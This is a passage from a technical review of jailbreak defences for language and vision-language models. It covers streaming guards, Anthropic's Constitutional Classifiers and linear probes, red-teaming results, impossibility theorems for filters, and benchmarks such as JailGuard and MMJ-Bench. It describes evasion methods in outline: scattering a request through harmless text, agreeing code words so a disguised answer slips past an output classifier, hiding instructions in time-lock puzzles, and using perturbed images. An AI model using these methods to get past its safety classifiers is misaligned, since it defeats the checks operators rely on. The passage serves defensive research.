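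"Controversial" covers content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on an operator's rules. The guard treats it as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

The two-token rule reduces false alarms by requiring two triggers in a row. In its comparison of streaming guards, *NExT-Guard* (2026) counts an answer as unsafe if the guard triggers at any point, so a long answer has many chances to set it off. If each token had an independent 0.01% chance of a false trigger, a harmless answer of 500 tokens would set off the guard about 5% of the time. The two-token rule would almost eliminate such errors if they were independent, but neighbouring tokens share nearly all their context, so the real benefit is probably much smaller.

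Training a guard like this requires labels for individual tokens, but safety datasets usually label only complete answers. Zhao and colleagues therefore located the start of the harm automatically. For each token in an unsafe answer, they cut the answer off there and had several language models continue it. If the generative guard judged at least 85% of the continuations unsafe or controversial, the token became a candidate for where the harm began.

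That test alone can mark a harmless opening as unsafe, because some models would continue it harmfully whatever the last word was. A large Qwen model therefore also judged only the text up to that point. The first token that met both tests became the boundary, and every token from there on received the answer's label.

The streaming guard was slightly less accurate than the generative one, which receives the whole answer. On English answers, its average F1 was between 79.2 and 81.8, which was 1.9 to 2.8 points lower than the generative guard's, depending on model size. The gap was larger for the smallest version on multilingual queries, where it scored 64.4 against the generative guard's 74.8. All these averages use the better of the strict and loose modes on each test set. An operator has to choose a mode in advance, so results in use would probably be somewhat lower.

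Zhao and colleagues also measured how quickly the guard reacts. People marked the first harmful sentence in 813 answers, and the guard's first flag fell within that sentence in about 86% of cases. The user could still read part of the sentence before the flag, so an operator may want to hold back a short stretch of text. On 569 examples that also included the model's written reasoning, the guard detected the harm within 128 tokens only about 67% of the time. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the informal, loosely structured way models reason.

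The streaming guard's main advantage over a generative guard is that it needs less computation, because it processes each token only once. A generative guard has to process everything so far again each time it checks a partial answer. If it checks every 32 tokens, it processes 16,896 tokens in total for an answer of 1,024 tokens, over 16 times the answer's length.

A flag need not end the conversation. In one experiment, it made the target model go back and try again, a streaming counterpart to ECSO's second answer. When the model answered without written reasoning, this added an average of 70 tokens to the user's wait. All the tests in the Qwen report used text alone, so the picture-symbol experiment is the only one here that shows how the guard handles attacks through images.

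### Constitutional Classifiers and their successor

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, designed its classifiers for a narrower range of harm, mainly help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to permit and to restrict. For chemical weapons, for example, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals.

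A language model without safety training generates queries and answers for every item on the list. The team then varies these examples by translating and paraphrasing them and by applying known jailbreak methods. Two language models learn from the results. One checks the query before the target model answers, and the other checks the answer without the query. At every token, this second classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful:

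p(y = 1 | t₁, …, t_k)

Here y is 1 for a harmful answer and t₁ to t_k are the tokens so far. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses in this design. An attacker could scatter the pieces of a request through a long harmless text, where the query classifier missed them, or have the target model disguise its answer. For example, if the query establishes that "food flavouring" stands for a restricted chemical, the answer can look like a recipe to a classifier that never receives the query.

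The remedy is an exchange classifier, which first checks the query and then judges each new part of the answer together with the query. Scattered pieces often become visible once the target model starts to reassemble them, and code words are easier to recognise next to the text that defines them.

The exchange classifier was itself a sizeable language model, and running it on every answer cost about 50% more than the two separate classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues cut the cost by adding a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the target model's own hidden states:

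z_t = w · h_t + b

Here h_t joins the hidden states from all layers at token t, and w and b are learned in training. Like HiddenDetect and SALLIE, the probe uses the target model's internal activity, but it keeps running while the model answers. The target model has already computed the hidden states, so the probe adds almost no computation. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate model with four billion parameters.

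Like Zhao and colleagues, they had labels only for whole exchanges. A harmful answer and a harmless one can open with the same sentence, and ordinary training would push the probe's estimate for that sentence towards 50%. Instead of locating the first harmful token, they changed how much each token counts in training. The score z_t is first averaged over 16 tokens, giving z̄_t, and the error at token t then receives the weight

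w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s / τ)

The sum runs over all tokens s scored during training, and τ is 1. A token with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. Training therefore barely penalises the probe for rating an innocent opening as harmless, even if the answer later becomes harmful. A confident false alarm in a harmless answer is penalised heavily, which suits a system where one flag ends the answer.

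In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and passes suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. On stored attacks, combining the two worked better than combining two separate classifiers, apparently because the probe and the classifier made different mistakes.

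### Red-teaming results, refusals and cost

Both Anthropic papers rely on red teaming, in which people try to break a defence to find its weaknesses. The red teamers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field.

In Sharma and colleagues' 2025 test, 405 people had access to an early version and could earn up to $15,000. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it, and nobody got it to answer all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. The best attempt got six answers with a level of detail similar to the unprotected model's.

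The thousands of hours of human attacks tested an early version, which refused far too many harmless requests for ordinary use. A later version refused over 95% of new jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% for the target model alone. It raised the refusal rate on real Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Cunningham and colleagues report both kinds of result for each of four systems. They count an attack as high-risk if it gets the system to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. They report each system's compute relative to the first system, which is their own version of the 2025 design.

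| System | High-risk attacks found | Red-team queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate query and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system had the lowest rate of high-risk attacks per query, but one attack is too few for a precise estimate. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 such attacks on average. If attempts were independent, that many queries would produce one or none about 12% of the time, so chance could account for the difference. The target models, the questions and the rewards also changed between tests.

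No red teamer in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. The third system had also passed this test, but experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for it with automated tools and a lot of work. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a system would withstand a more determined attacker.

The fall in refusals since 2025 was also probably smaller than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% of queries with the 0.38% in the earlier paper, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The saving in computation is much clearer. The final system needs about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier and less than a twenty-eighth as much as the older design. If the older design still added 23.7% to the computation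 needed to run the target model, the final system would add less than 1%.

The descriptions of the successor's red teaming and automated tests don't mention images, and the 2025 classifiers were trained on generated text. The results show that screening can withstand prolonged human attacks in text, but not how well it works when part of the exchange is an image.

### Disguised answers, context and tools

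A disguised answer breaks the first condition of the readable-answer argument. But the disguise also makes the target model less accurate, because the model has to solve the problem and encode the solution at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without a disguise, and 49% and 32.3% under two attacks that broke up the request and obscured the answer. The gap between the two attacks worries them because it suggests that other attacks could preserve more of the model's ability.

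Images may make disguise harder to detect. An exchange classifier can interpret code words because the query defines them, but a classifier that receives only the typed text would miss definitions placed in an image. It would need to accept images, as Llama Guard 3 Vision does, or receive a reliable transcript. The probe might still react, because the image affects the target model's hidden states. A perturbed image might also change those states in the attacker's favour. Neither possibility has been tested.

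The second condition fails when harm depends on context, as with the encouraging reply in SIUO's rooftop example. Streaming makes ambiguity worse because the guard has to decide before the rest of the answer can clarify what a phrase means. Zhao and colleagues list this as a limitation of their streaming guard, along with paraphrase and deliberate obfuscation.

Some harm comes from a model's actions rather than its answer, as when it sends emails before it has finished writing. An operator can screen each command the model gives its tools, but it may be hard to tell from the command whether it is harmful. The same command to delete a folder could remove temporary files or the only copy of a company's accounts. The red-teaming programmes measured harmful information in answers, so they provide no evidence about harmful actions.

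The software around a classifier can fail too. In the 2025 programme, an error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until Sharma and colleagues traced it to this error.

### What theory implies about filters weaker than the model

*LLM Censorship* (2023) asks in its subtitle whether controlling a model's output is a machine-learning challenge or a computer security problem. A classifier that is right on 99% of past attacks would count as a success in machine learning, but a security engineer has to assume that the attacker will look for the remaining 1%. An attacker can also agree on a code with the target model, or ask for several harmless pieces and assemble them elsewhere. If each piece is acceptable by itself, better accuracy on single answers wouldn't help.

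Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove limits on filters outside the model. Their main theorem concerns input filters. For any program G that generates a wide variety of innocent prompts, there are a second program G′, about as fast as G, and a language model M′ such that prompts from G′ can make M′ produce harmful output, but no filter much faster than M′ can tell them from G's prompts.

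The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long series of calculations to solve. A language model picks each word partly at random, and the proof hides a puzzle in those random choices, so the prompt reads like any other. M′ has time to recover the puzzle, solve it and follow the instruction inside. A faster filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't detect that the prompt contains an instruction.

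The theorem's three main assumptions are that time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter is much faster than the model, and that the filter lacks full access to the model's internals while in use. The second holds for most small guard models, because an operator has little reason to run a guard that needs as much compute as the target. It doesn't hold for JailGuard, which runs the target model eight times. Two other theorems also cover slower filters, but they assume that the model cooperates with the attacker through a secret or public key.

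The theorem shows that such a model exists, but not that any model in use behaves this way. Ball and colleagues accept that M′ is contrived, but reply that artificial-looking weaknesses have led to real attacks before, citing the 2016 theft of over $60 million from Ethereum, a blockchain platform. The scattered requests that got past Anthropic's query classifier are a milder case of the same problem, in which the target model pieces together something that the filter did not.

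Output filters face a different limit. Ball and colleagues show that for every model M, there is a model M′ of similar speed, and a standard of harm, such that M′ produces harmful answers that no efficient filter can distinguish from M's answers. This holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model and also reads the prompt. The result also rests on time-lock puzzles, but it matters only where harm is difficult to judge from the answer, as in their example of a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. They argue that sometimes the only way to find out how harmful an action is would be to carry it out, which is a serious problem for screening a model's use of tools.

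The limit on input filters therefore applies more widely than the limit on output filters. An input filter can fail even when the resulting answer would be plainly harmful, because it is hard to predict what the model will do. Ball and colleagues say that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise in the answer, and the readable-answer argument relies on this case. Anthropic's probe also falls outside the main theorem's assumptions because it reads the target model's internals, but that doesn't guarantee that a linear formula would find the hidden instruction.

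## How detection accuracy is compared: JailGuard's results table and MMJ-Bench

Developers usually choose the attacks, target model and threshold when they test their own defence, so scores from different papers are a poor basis for ranking defences. Running several defences on the same inputs gives a better comparison. Zhang and colleagues did this in the 2025 version of the JailGuard paper, and Weng and colleagues did it independently in MMJ-Bench.

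### JailGuard's image results as counts

The JailGuard paper gives each method's accuracy, precision and recall on 400 image attacks and 600 harmless image inputs, which is enough to calculate the counts. JailGuard's recall was 88.25%, so it caught 353 attacks. Its precision was 74.0%, so it flagged 353 / 0.74 = 477 inputs, of which 124 were harmless. It correctly passed the other 476 harmless inputs, and (353 + 476) / 1,000 gives the reported accuracy of 82.9%.

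The same calculation works for the other methods. The table includes JailGuard's best and worst single alterations, and a detector that calls everything harmless.

| Method | Attacks caught (of 400) | Harmless inputs flagged (of 600) | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard, default mix | 353 | 124 | 74.0% | 82.9% |
| JailGuard, greyscale only | 307 | 96 | 76.2% | 81.1% |
| JailGuard, colour jitter only | 306 | 137 | 69.1% | 76.9% |
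| ECSO's detector | 136 | 29 | 82.4% | 70.7% |
| Self-reminder | 42 | 27 | 60.9% | 61.5% |
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | undefined | 60.0% |

An accuracy of 70.7% is only 10.7 points better than having no detector, and Self-reminder's 61.5% is only 1.5 points better. JailGuard caught 217 more attacks than ECSO's detector but also raised 95 more false alarms. ECSO's detector had higher precision because it flagged few inputs, not because it found most of the attacks.

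In the text results, a perplexity filter caught 99.4% of attacks, the highest recall of any method, but it also flagged about 94% of harmless prompts. Its accuracy was 43.2%, well below the 60% that a detector would get by flagging nothing. A detector that relies on a language model's verdict also had slightly higher recall than JailGuard, 87.8% against 86.1%, but it flagged 38% of harmless prompts, compared with 14% for JailGuard. The language-model detector wrongly flagged a request for a list of red wines, apparently because the user had asked for "bullets", meaning bullet points.

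The 2023 version of the JailGuard paper didn't compare JailGuard with a baseline on images. JailGuard's best image accuracy was 89.38%, or 143 correct out of 160, on a set in which half the inputs were attacks. The 2025 figure is lower, but the later set has different attacks and a different share of harmless inputs, so the drop doesn't mean that JailGuard got worse.

### When attacks are rare

Zhang and colleagues included more harmless inputs than attacks because harmless queries are more common in real use. But 40% of their inputs are still attacks, which is probably far more than most services receive. Suppose instead that a service receives 10,000 queries and 100 of them are attacks. JailGuard's false positive rate was 124/600, or 20.7%, and the ECSO detector's was 29/600, or 4.8%. If recall and false positive rates stayed the same, the results would be:

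| Method | Attacks caught (of 100) | Harmless queries flagged (of 9,900) | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard | 88 | about 2,050 | 4.1% | 79.4% |
| ECSO's detector | 34 | about 480 | 6.6% | 94.6% |
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | undefined | 99.0% |

The accuracy ranking is now reversed, although neither detector has changed. At these error rates, ECSO's detector is more accurate whenever attacks make up less than about 23% of queries. When attacks are rare, accuracy depends mostly on how often a detector raises false alarms.

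An operator can instead compare the two kinds of error directly. In this example, JailGuard catches about 54 more attacks than ECSO's detector but also raises about 1,570 more false alarms, or 29 for each additional attack caught. JailGuard is the better choice only if missing an attack is at least 29 times as bad as refusing a harmless query. That could be true if the attack seeks detailed weapon instructions, but is unlikely if it seeks a rude joke.

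### Limits of the JailGuard comparison

The biggest limitation of the JailGuard comparison is that Zhang and colleagues ran ECSO's detector on the inputs, although its self-check is more accurate on answers. The comparison therefore includes no post-query defence on images.

A post-query defence might have done well on this set, because every attack in it had already drawn a harmful answer from MiniGPT-4. One such defence, ECSO, removed about 73% of harmful answers and flagged under 1% of ordinary ones in its own tests on LLaVA-1.5. A check that caught 73% of these attacks and flagged 1% of the harmless inputs would be 88.6% accurate, making it more accurate than JailGuard. This estimate is rough because MiniGPT-4 may judge answers less accurately than LLaVA, but it means the table can't support a general preference for pre-query defences.

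The detectors in the table also have different false positive rates. A fair test would require raising JailGuard's threshold until it flagged only 29 harmless inputs, as ECSO's detector did. Zhang and colleagues plotted JailGuard's results for thresholds from 0.001 to 1. With most image alterations, it was most accurate between 0.01 and 0.03. With some, such as the black mask, accuracy fell sharply as the threshold rose and then recovered, because the divergences of many attacks lay in a narrow range. JailGuard's recall at a lower false positive rate is therefore hard to estimate from the table's single result.

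JailGuard's score includes results on the 70% of the data that Zhang and colleagues used for tuning. For example, if its accuracy was 84% on those 700 image inputs, it was only about 80% on the other 300. This overlap is unlikely to explain the 12-point lead over ECSO's detector, since even the worst single alteration beat that detector by six points. But it could explain why the default mix scored 1.8 points higher than greyscale alone. Tuning does affect the score, since replacing the tuned probabilities with random ones lowered accuracy by 3.2 points in the text tests.

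Self-reminder never labels an input as an attack, so Zhang and colleagues instead counted an input as detected if the target model's answer contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry". This method misses refusals that use none of these phrases, and it can count an apology for a blurry picture as a detection.

Keyword scoring is a bigger problem for text, because half the text attacks are hijacking attacks, which a defence can stop without producing a refusal. Some text baselines may therefore have stopped more attacks than were counted. SmoothLLM's score, however, benefited from selection, because Zhang and colleagues tried it with four to eight copies and reported its best result.

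### How MMJ-Bench compares attacks

Weng and colleagues turned 200 harmful requests from HarmBench into image-and-text inputs using six attacks. FigStep and the MM-SafetyBench method use rendered text. HADES combines rendered text, a generated picture and computed noise. VisualAdv, ImgJP and AttackVLM leave the request in the typed text and add a perturbed image. VisualAdv has three versions with different noise limits, so there are eight sets of attacks in total. The targets were the six open models on which JailGuard's recall varied so widely.

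GPT-4 and a classifier from HarmBench each judged the answers. Their judgements mostly matched for perturbed images but not for pictures with readable content. FigStep's average attack success rate was 51.7% with GPT-4 and 25.1% with the classifier, while ImgJP's was 46.1% and 42.1%. HADES was therefore the most successful attack when GPT-4 judged, and ImgJP when the classifier did. Weng and colleagues suspect that models often describe the harmful content of a picture without carrying out the request, and that only GPT-4 counts such descriptions as harmful. They used the classifier for all the defence results.

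As in the original MM-SafetyBench tests, some attacks failed only because the model misunderstood the task. InstructBLIP often just repeated the words in a FigStep image. MiniGPT-4 misread the task as a request to create a picture and apologised that it couldn't. A keyword count would record that apology as a refusal.

The average attack success rate was 22.6% for the typed request alone, 39.9% with a blank image attached, and 37.6% with images perturbed by the three versions of VisualAdv. On most of the models, then, the computed noise added little to the effect of attaching any image. InstructBLIP was the clear exception, with a rate of 10.5% for blank images and 38% to 47.5% for VisualAdv.

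Blank images were as effective as VisualAdv on LLaVA-1.5 (59% against 48.5% to 58.5%), but CIDER would probably let them through because they have no noise to remove. The typed request in these attacks is openly harmful, so a text guard, which MMJ-Bench didn't include, might have caught many of them without examining the image.

### What the defences in MMJ-Bench achieved

MMJ-Bench tests JailGuard, CIDER, two versions of AdaShield, and VLGuard. JailGuard, CIDER, and AdaShield act before the target model answers, while VLGuard is a dataset for training the target model to refuse harmful image-and-text requests. None checks a finished answer, so MMJ-Bench has no results for post-query defences. The target model refused every query that JailGuard or CIDER flagged.

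The table gives attack success rates averaged over the six models, except for VLGuard, whose averages cover only four. A dash means that Weng and colleagues did not test that combination.

| Attack | No defence | JailGuard | CIDER | AdaShield-A | VLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 25.1% | 12.0% | – | 0.9% | 8.5% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 22.2% | 11.7% | – | 2.0% | 7.5% |
| HADES | 26.4% | 15.5% | – | 2.8% | 2.9% |
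| VisualAdv, three versions | 37.6% | 25.5% | 6.4% | – | 3.0% |
| ImgJP | 42.1% | 20.8% | 2.7% | – | 2.3% |
| AttackVLM | 38.1% | 19.6% | – | – | 0.8% |

The specialised defences worked well on the attacks they were built for. AdaShield-A's safety prompt almost eliminated attacks with readable content, and CIDER stopped most of those with perturbed images. JailGuard was the only separate check that Weng and colleagues ran on every attack, and it was the least effective. VLGuard had low average attack success rates throughout, but it reduced FigStep's success rate on Qwen-VL only from 42% to 33%.

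Small differences in this table mean little, because the researchers probably tested CIDER and AdaShield-A on fewer than the 200 queries they used without a defence. CIDER's rates are all multiples of 1/160, allowing for rounding, and AdaShield-A's are consistent with 175 queries.

The defences also had very different effects on ordinary tasks. The next table shows scores on MM-Vet, where higher is better.

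| Model | No defence | JailGuard | CIDER | AdaShield-A | VLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.306 | 0.285 | 0.191 | 0.152 | 0.307 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 0.305 | 0.298 | 0.262 | 0.372 | 0.333 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.492 | 0.246 | 0.292 | 0.495 | 0.504 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.261 | 0.179 | 0.127 | 0.299 | – |
| MiniGPT-4, 7B | 0.227 | 0.044 | 0.130 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| MiniGPT-4, 13B | 0.197 | 0.049 | 0.161 | 0.247 | – |

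JailGuard lowered the score by an average of 38% across the six models, and CIDER lowered it by 35%. Weng and colleagues attribute these drops to the detectors mistaking harmless queries for attacks. AdaShield-A halved LLaVA-1.5's score, although they describe its effect as minimal or positive, so an operator would need to test it on the model it will protect.

VLGuard seems to perform best, with low attack success and almost no loss on MM-Vet. However, MM-Vet can't show whether a model has started to refuse harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, because it consists of ordinary questions about pictures, few of which look dangerous.

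### Telling harmful from harmless, or just refusing more

In *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied 28 defences, including combinations, that change the target model, its instructions or its input. They left out separate filters that run before or after the model.

They distinguish two effects. A safety shift makes the model more likely to refuse everything, harmful or not. Harmfulness discrimination widens the gap between how it treats harmful and harmless queries. To measure them, the researchers asked the model whether it would comply with a query x or refuse it, and took the probability of the "refuse" option as p(x). They then computed two quantities:

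mean shift = average p(x) with the defence − average p(x) without it

distance change = distance between the harmful and harmless distributions of p(x) with the defence − the same distance without it

They calculated the mean shift separately for harmful and harmless queries. The distance can be measured with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is related to the KL divergence that JailGuard uses.

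Suppose a model's average refusal probability is 0.4 for harmful queries and 0.2 for harmless ones. A defence that raises them to 0.7 and 0.5 produces a safety shift, because both rise by 0.3 and the gap stays the same. A defence that changes them to 0.6 and 0.1 improves discrimination, because the gap widens to 0.5. For a detector, a safety shift is like lowering the threshold, and better discrimination is like raising the AUROC.

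On LLaVA-1.5-13B, safety instructions and safety training mainly produced a safety shift. Rewriting the query, for instance by adding a description of the image, improved discrimination. Randomly altering the image or text had little effect. Long and colleagues expected this because the attacks in their test contained no computed noise.

p(x) only roughly predicts how the models behave. They were more cautious when asked whether they would refuse than when they actually answered, and the rank correlation between stated and actual refusals across defences was 0.59. The researchers therefore also used keywords to count actual refusals on MM-SafetyBench and MOSSBench, with both harmful and harmless queries for each. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5.

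| Defence | MM-SafetyBench: harmful refused | MM-SafetyBench: harmless answered | MOSSBench: harmful refused | MOSSBench: harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 98% | 14% | 97% |
| Safety instruction | 12% | 96% | 32% | 96% |
| Examples of refusals and answers | 15% | 97% | 37% | 95% |
| Safety training on SPA-VL | 20% | 95% | 50% | 88% |
| Image description added | 9% | 98% | 21% | 98% |
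| Examples + safety training | 60% | 90% | 65% | 77% |
| Description + safety instruction | 34% | 96% | 53% | 79% |
| Description + safety instruction, image removed | 96% | 25% | 93% | 16% |
| Training on VLGuard and ordinary data | 97% | 43% | 76% | 58% |

The last row shows that training LLaVA on VLGuard mixed with ordinary data made it refuse 97% of the harmful MM-SafetyBench queries, but it answered only 43% of the harmless ones. Without the ordinary data, it answered 9%. Weng and colleagues also mixed in ordinary data. Their version may have refused fewer harmless queries because the training set-ups differed, but its MM-Vet score of 0.307 is not evidence that it did.

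In another row, LLaVA received a description and a safety instruction but no image. It answered 16% of the harmless MOSSBench queries, yet its MM-Vet score fell only from 29.1 to 24.4. A benchmark that relies on MM-Vet alone can therefore miss severe over-refusal of suspicious-looking queries like those in MOSSBench.

### Combining defences

Long and colleagues expected two defences of the same kind to strengthen one effect, and two of different kinds to balance safety and helpfulness better. The results fit the first prediction well. Examples of refusals and safety training both produce a safety shift. On MM-SafetyBench, they raised refusals of harmful queries from 6% to 15% and 20% respectively when used alone, and to 60% when combined. The model also answered fewer harmless queries, most clearly on MOSSBench, where the share fell from 97% to 77%.

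The refusal counts give less support to the second prediction. Adding a description to the safety instruction raised refusals of harmful MOSSBench queries from 32% to 53%, but answers to harmless ones fell from 96% to 79%. Combining examples with safety training led to more refusals of harmful queries (65%) and almost as many answers to harmless ones. On the smaller LLaVA, the combinations with the highest average of the two rates paired defences that both produce a safety shift.

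On the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, no combination averaged higher on MOSSBench than the examples alone, which averaged 0.72. Combining defences therefore doesn't always improve the result, and the effect can depend on the size of the model.

Because this study leaves out separate filters, it doesn't show what happens when an operator combines a pre-query detector with a post-query one. The effect would depend on the blocking rule. Blocking a query if either detector flags it raises both recall and false alarms, much like a safety shift, whereas blocking only if both detectors flag it lowers them.

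The two detectors in the JailGuard table give a rough idea of how the rules compare, though both were run on inputs. If their errors were independent, the "either" rule would catch about 92 of the 100 attacks in the earlier example and flag about 2,430 harmless queries. The "both" rule would catch only 30 attacks but flag about 100 harmless queries. ECSO's detector alone catches 34 attacks and flags 480 harmless queries, so requiring both detectors to agree would remove nearly four-fifths of its false alarms but miss four more attacks. Real detectors tend to make some of the same mistakes, which would reduce the benefit of combining them.

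### Newer benchmarks

MMJ-Bench covers four defences, and its models are now old. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) is a larger toolkit with 13 attacks, 15 defences and 18 models. Ten of the models are open, including Qwen3-VL, and eight are commercial, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5.

The harmful requests cover 50 categories in nine risk areas. GPT-4o wrote most of the requests, as questions, commands or statements, and an image generator made a picture of each request's key phrase. The attacks include computed noise, pictures that distract the model, and requests that split the harmful intent between image and text.

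Jia and colleagues also replaced the single attack success rate with three scores: how much harm the answer could do, how closely it matches the request, and how detailed it is. The harm score ranges from minor harm to one person to a catastrophe for society. An ordinary success rate counts a vague hint the same as complete instructions, so it may not show that a defence mainly stops trivial harms, or that it makes the remaining answers much less useful to an attacker.

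Their findings are broadly similar to those of the older comparisons. Some defences greatly reduced harm but made the model less helpful, while others kept it helpful but left weaknesses. Resistance to different attacks also varied considerably between models, so it is still necessary to test a defence on the model it will protect, even with newer and larger models.

OmniSafeBench-MM includes MLLM-Protector, Llama Guard 3 and the text guard ShieldLM as defences that check answers. But it uses Llama Guard 4 and GuardReasoner-VL only on inputs, so a difference in results between checking inputs and checking answers could come from the choice of guard. It also groups ECSO with the input defences, although ECSO is a post-query defence, so averaging the results by group would credit some of the benefit of checking answers to checking inputs.

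The most recent large benchmark, *Omni-UBench*, tests guards only on queries. It has 183,977 samples from 37 sources, covering text, images, audio and video, and compares seven general-purpose models with eight dedicated guards. Large general-purpose models did well without guard training. The dedicated guards still had trouble with sophisticated jailbreaks and with harmful intent spread across image and text.

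Only 21.9% of the samples in *Omni-UBench* are harmless, whereas most of JailGuard's are. A detector that flagged everything would therefore reach 78% accuracy and an F1 score of about 0.88 on the full collection. *Omni-UBench* scores safety, treatment of harmless queries and reliability separately before combining them, so that flagging everything is not rewarded.

More than half of the samples are jailbreaks, of 22 kinds, but they come from existing collections and nobody adapted them to the guards under test. Attacks adapted to a known defence often succeed at much higher rates than those in fixed test sets, so scores on such sets are best treated as optimistic estimates.
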